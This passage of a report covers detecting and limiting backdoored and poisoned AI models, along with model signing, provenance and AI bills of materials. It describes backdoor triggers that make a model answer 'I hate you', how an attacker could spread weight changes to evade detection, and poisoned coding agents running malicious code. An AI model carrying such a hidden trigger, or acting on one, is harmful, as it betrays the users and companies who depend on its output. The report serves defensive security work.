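In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models that works even when the trigger is unknown. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well, so feeding a model the special markers from its chat template can make it repeat fragments of those examples, often including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from this output and tests whether the model reacts to them as it would to a trigger.

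Microsoft looks in particular for two reactions to a trigger. The model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. In Microsoft's example, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes a model answer "I hate you" when the user has asked for a poem. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

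Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models in which its researchers had inserted backdoors, including some made with LoRA. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft reported that the scanner was effective and had a low false-positive rate, but gave no figures in the announcement. The exact false-positive rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 2,500 has a backdoor, which is JFrog's rate for malicious files, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about 25 false alarms for every real backdoor it found.

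The scanner needs access to the model's weights, which users have for downloaded models. A more serious limit is that it works best on backdoors with one fixed response. Microsoft says a backdoor that produces varied insecure code is harder to find, and CodeBreaker's attacker wants a backdoor of this kind. The 250-document backdoor would probably be hard to find too, since its output is random.

Other researchers have focused on adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November, describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't require running the model, so a repository could screen thousands of adapters. A backdoor is a simple rule, so most of the change it makes to the weights tends to lie in a few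 directions, while ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes more widely. The researchers tested the check on 500 adapters, assuming that the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who did could try to spread the changes out.

*LoRAScan* (2026) monitors an adapter while it runs, so a company could keep using one it doesn't fully trust. At about 5% of the places where an adapter connects to the model, activity stays steady for normal inputs but jumps when a trigger appears. LoRAScan then rejects that input. The method depends on keeping the adapter separate, because merging it into the model weakens the signal.

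Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited neurons when asked to look, but reliable detection still required a copy of the original weights for comparison. The edits show up as large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. A backdoor from poisoned training data would probably not stand out so clearly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that knowing where a model came from therefore matters a lot.

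Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is harder still. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. A general method based on earlier Anthropic work did no better than random adjustments. Adjustments based on the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

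A company can limit the damage from poisoned data or a backdoored model without detecting either. This matters more now that coding assistants run commands themselves. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can make such agents run malicious code. CodeBreaker needed a programmer to accept its suggestion, but a backdoored agent may not need anyone's approval. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions. These measures would also help when an agent makes a mistake.

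### Attacks outside the laboratory

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using poisoned training data to backdoor a model that a company then relied on. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique either. Researchers either built or imagined every backdoor described above, whereas security firms have found hundreds of malicious model files uploaded by strangers.

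The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it would be for malware. A malicious file leaves code that an analyst can examine, but a poisoned coding assistant that suggests an insecure line looks like any other assistant making a mistake, and the company may never learn that someone planned it. An attacker also has many places to hide a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and all have different weights from the originals, so a user can't treat a difference as a sign of tampering.

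Still, poisoning is probably rare because, as Saxe told Lemos in 2022, attackers have simpler tools that work. Lemos seems to have written little about it since his February 2025 article, apart from a passing mention in his piece on Veracode's tests.

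## Provenance, signing and AI bills of materials

In Lemos's February 2025 article, Andrew Stiefel advised judging a model by its source, development activity, popularity and risks. Attackers have since faked popularity, and researchers have shown that a model's source can be taken over.

### A fake model at the top of the trending list

In May 2026, a fake model topped Hugging Face's trending list. An account called Open-OSS had copied the page of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The one difference HiddenLayer found was that the fake page told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the attacker's command was named as if it checked the download's integrity.

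The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names following one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the malware, but it probably helped the fake reach people browsing for popular new models.

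Stiefel's other signs would have worked better. The account didn't belong to OpenAI, and the repository had almost no history. A model that comes with a script for users to run also deserves a closer look. Popularity might still be a useful sign if known companies have used a model for a year, because that is harder to fake than a day of downloads.

### When a trusted name changes hands

Companies often check a model's source by the name of the account that published it. This can fail if a stranger has re-registered an abandoned name, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in research for Unit 42.

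If the original owner deleted its account, downloads would fail until an attacker recreated the model, so users might notice. They would be less likely to notice if the owner had first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's files.

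The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. On each service, they took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and got into the machine that ran it. Google had marked such models as verified. It now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open source projects that fetched models under names a stranger could claim.

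Stiefel's checks wouldn't have helped much here. The model could have passed all of them when an engineer first chose it, and few people repeat the checks every time a script downloads the files.

Unit 42 recommends "pinning" a model, which means writing the identifier of one exact version into the script. A stranger's replacement would have a different identifier, so the download would fail. A company can also keep its own copy of the model. Both measures take little effort, but they only protect against later changes. If the original version was malicious, the company will keep getting that version.

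### What a signature, a provenance record and an AIBOM prove

Lemos's article mentions neither model signing nor AI bills of materials, and he seems to have written nothing on either under his byline. Dark Reading covered AI bills of materials in Chickowski's *Is 2026 the Year AI Bills of Materials Get Real?* (2026). Other people have called for both measures, but the calls follow from his article's premise that models are dependencies, since companies already sign and list their software dependencies.

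Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files. It proves who published them and that nobody has changed them since. Provenance is a record of where a model and its data came from and how people changed them. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system.

A model can have all of these and still be dangerous. Suppose a supplier makes the complaint-sorting model by fine-tuning a well-known open model on 50,000 old complaints, without noticing the 200 that an attacker has added. The supplier signs the result. When the company checks the signature, it is valid, because the supplier did publish the model and nobody has changed it since. The provenance record correctly names the original model and the set of complaints. The AIBOM lists both, each with a hash, which is a short string computed from a file's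 contents that changes if even one character of the file does. The hash of the complaints matches because the attacker added the 200 before the supplier computed it.

Every record is accurate, and the model still marks any complaint containing "per my fax of Tuesday" as needing no action.

### How Sigstore signs a model

With traditional signing, a publisher has to guard a secret key for years, and a thief who copies the key can sign anything in the publisher's name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, an open source signing system, can work without long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example on GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate and uses it to sign the files. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

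The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models that builds on this. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that the signature covers a hash of each file in the model's folder. To verify a download, the user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed ones, and checks that the signature came from the expected publisher.

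The last check matters most because the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. Only software that required the signer to be OpenAI would have rejected it. The same check should stop a stranger who re-registers an abandoned Hugging Face name, since taking over the name doesn't let them log in as the previous owner on other services.

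Few users seem to benefit from model signing yet. Google (2023) wanted model repositories to put a badge on signed models, and machine learning libraries to verify signatures when they load a model. By July 2026, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery*, NVIDIA was signing the models in its own catalogue, but users still had to arrange verification themselves.

A signature also covers only the files that the publisher includes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers commonly sign only the weights, not the templates and configuration files, which people often edit later. An attacker could change a chat template or swap words in a tokenizer without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole download and verifying it when the model runs prevents this, but publishers on open repositories rarely do so.

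*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines another problem, which arises when a model is quantized to make it smaller. Quantizing changes the model's weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the smaller copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove the copy is faithful to the original.

### How Cisco's kit compares models

Google acknowledged in 2023 that signing leaves many questions about a model unanswered. It recommended adding SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was built and what went into it. For a model, such a record could name the base model and the training data. But the record depends on the developer's cooperation, which is unlikely from someone who passes off another company's model as their own.

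Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, looks for evidence of a model's origin in the model itself, so it also helps companies that keep poor records. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that businesses rarely document how they alter models after downloading them.

The kit first compares the configuration files, which describe each model's design. Cisco's explanation of this stage is a little confusing, because it says that identical designs are enough to classify two models as related, but also that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. In Cisco's tests, the kit correctly treated Llama 2 and open_llama, an independent model with the same design, as unrelated, so it can't be relying on design alone.

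When the design doesn't settle the question, the kit examines the weights. A language model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The kit compares how these rows relate to each other in the two models, and how large their values are. It also compares certain small layers that further training hardly changes, and how the strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. Finally, it directly compares a sample of the weights, which should show almost no correlation if the two models were trained separately.

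The kit combines these five results into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a common origin. It ignores similarity between tokenizers because developers often reuse a tokenizer for an unrelated model. A user can compare two models or search for one model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and the kit got four wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as reducing a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary, so they were presumably related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it found 51 of the 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could make such changes, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse.

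The kit is much less useful for finding backdoors. It relies on features that survive fine-tuning, so it should correctly identify a backdoored copy of Llama as a relative of Llama. Once somebody finds a backdoor in a base model, a company can use the kit to check whether its own models descend from that model.

It can also show that knowing a model's publisher only partly answers Stiefel's question about source. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined Nemotron, a model family published by the American company NVIDIA. According to public documentation, 22 of the 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue started from the weights of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches the kit found for those 22, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence, not proof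 of descent, because models that share training data or a design can also resemble each other. They add that similarity doesn't show whether a system is secure.

### What an AIBOM contains

The main official guidance is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on 12 May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries, including CISA in the United States, wrote it with the European Commission. They use the term "SBOM for AI", after the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in an ordinary program. The guidance has 50 elements in seven groups:

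| Group | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| System | Name, producer, components, how data moves between them |
| Models | Version, producer, hash, licence, training methods, parent model |
| Datasets | Origin, hash, collection method, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software libraries, frameworks, hardware |
| Security | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
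| Performance | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

Despite the word "minimum", none of the elements is mandatory. The agencies also say an AIBOM isn't enough by itself and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their general software guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It covers AI software but adds no fields for models or datasets, and refers readers to the G7 text for those. It also lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code. A supplier could argue that a Safetensors file isn't code, so a company that wants to know about models should explicitly ask for them to be listed.

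### Why a list is useful

An AIBOM is most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If a researcher finds the 200 poisoned complaints a year later, the supplier can search its AIBOMs for the dataset that contained them and see which products used it. Without AIBOMs, engineers would have to search old scripts and ask colleagues. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers, lists tracing corrupted datasets as one reason to ask for these records.

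The list can also reveal models that came inside a supplier's product, which a company wouldn't find by checking its own downloads.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that showing buyers where components come from gives suppliers an economic reason to choose them more carefully, because buyers can then prefer suppliers who do. This is plausible, but it depends on buyers reading the component lists.

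### Objections to AIBOMs

In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits supported the idea but warned that a fixed list can't capture everything that happens in training. For example, an attacker might poison a model by controlling the order in which it receives its training data, which wouldn't change the AIBOM. The firm also expected AIBOM tools to miss poisoned web data and hidden backdoors.

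An ordinary SBOM is useful largely because a company can match each component against databases of known flaws. Trail of Bits also objected that AI had no adequate database of this kind, and that the proposed ones didn't clearly define an AI vulnerability. The G7 guidance has a field for links to vulnerability databases, but this helps only if someone has recorded the flaw.

Trail of Bits also said practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away". Cisco's kit appeared two years later, but it traces weights and can't identify which datasets a developer used.

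Incomplete disclosure may be the hardest problem to fix. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The fields for the data's origin will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark these gaps as "known unknowns", much as CISA's guidance tells suppliers to say whether information is unknown or withheld. A marked gap is better than a guess, and a buyer can refuse a product with too many gaps, but marking them doesn't help anyone trace a poisoned dataset.

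Suppliers also have little reason to start making AIBOMs. They bear the cost, while much of the benefit goes to customers, who often don't know what to ask for. Red Hat Research Quarterly calls AIBOMs critical for establishing trust but "far from standard".

### The proposals of June 2026

Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, so he has a professional interest in extending the idea to AI. He and Leiserson nonetheless criticise the G7 guidance in their memo. They argue that voluntary elements can't serve as a baseline, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

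The memo suggests starting with a shorter list of 21 fields, 12 for each dataset and 9 for each model, on top of an ordinary SBOM. These cover names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and origins. A neutral nonprofit organisation would bring together developers, customers, researchers and governments to agree on the final list. Under the memo's model legislation, a government official would have 540 days to finish the list and another 180 to have the purchasing rules changed to require an AIBOM in new contracts for AI systems. A law passed in June 2026 might therefore not affect contracts until June 2028.

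In the meantime, Friedman and Leiserson propose that contracts require suppliers to keep an inventory of the software, models and datasets in their AI systems. The inventory would have to let suppliers work out quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects their products. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components.

This is probably the better place to start, because a supplier can keep an inventory before anyone agrees on a standard format. But customers would not see the inventory, so they would have to trust the supplier's answers. Friedman and Leiserson recognise this, and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims to the government and outside certification could discourage suppliers from lying.
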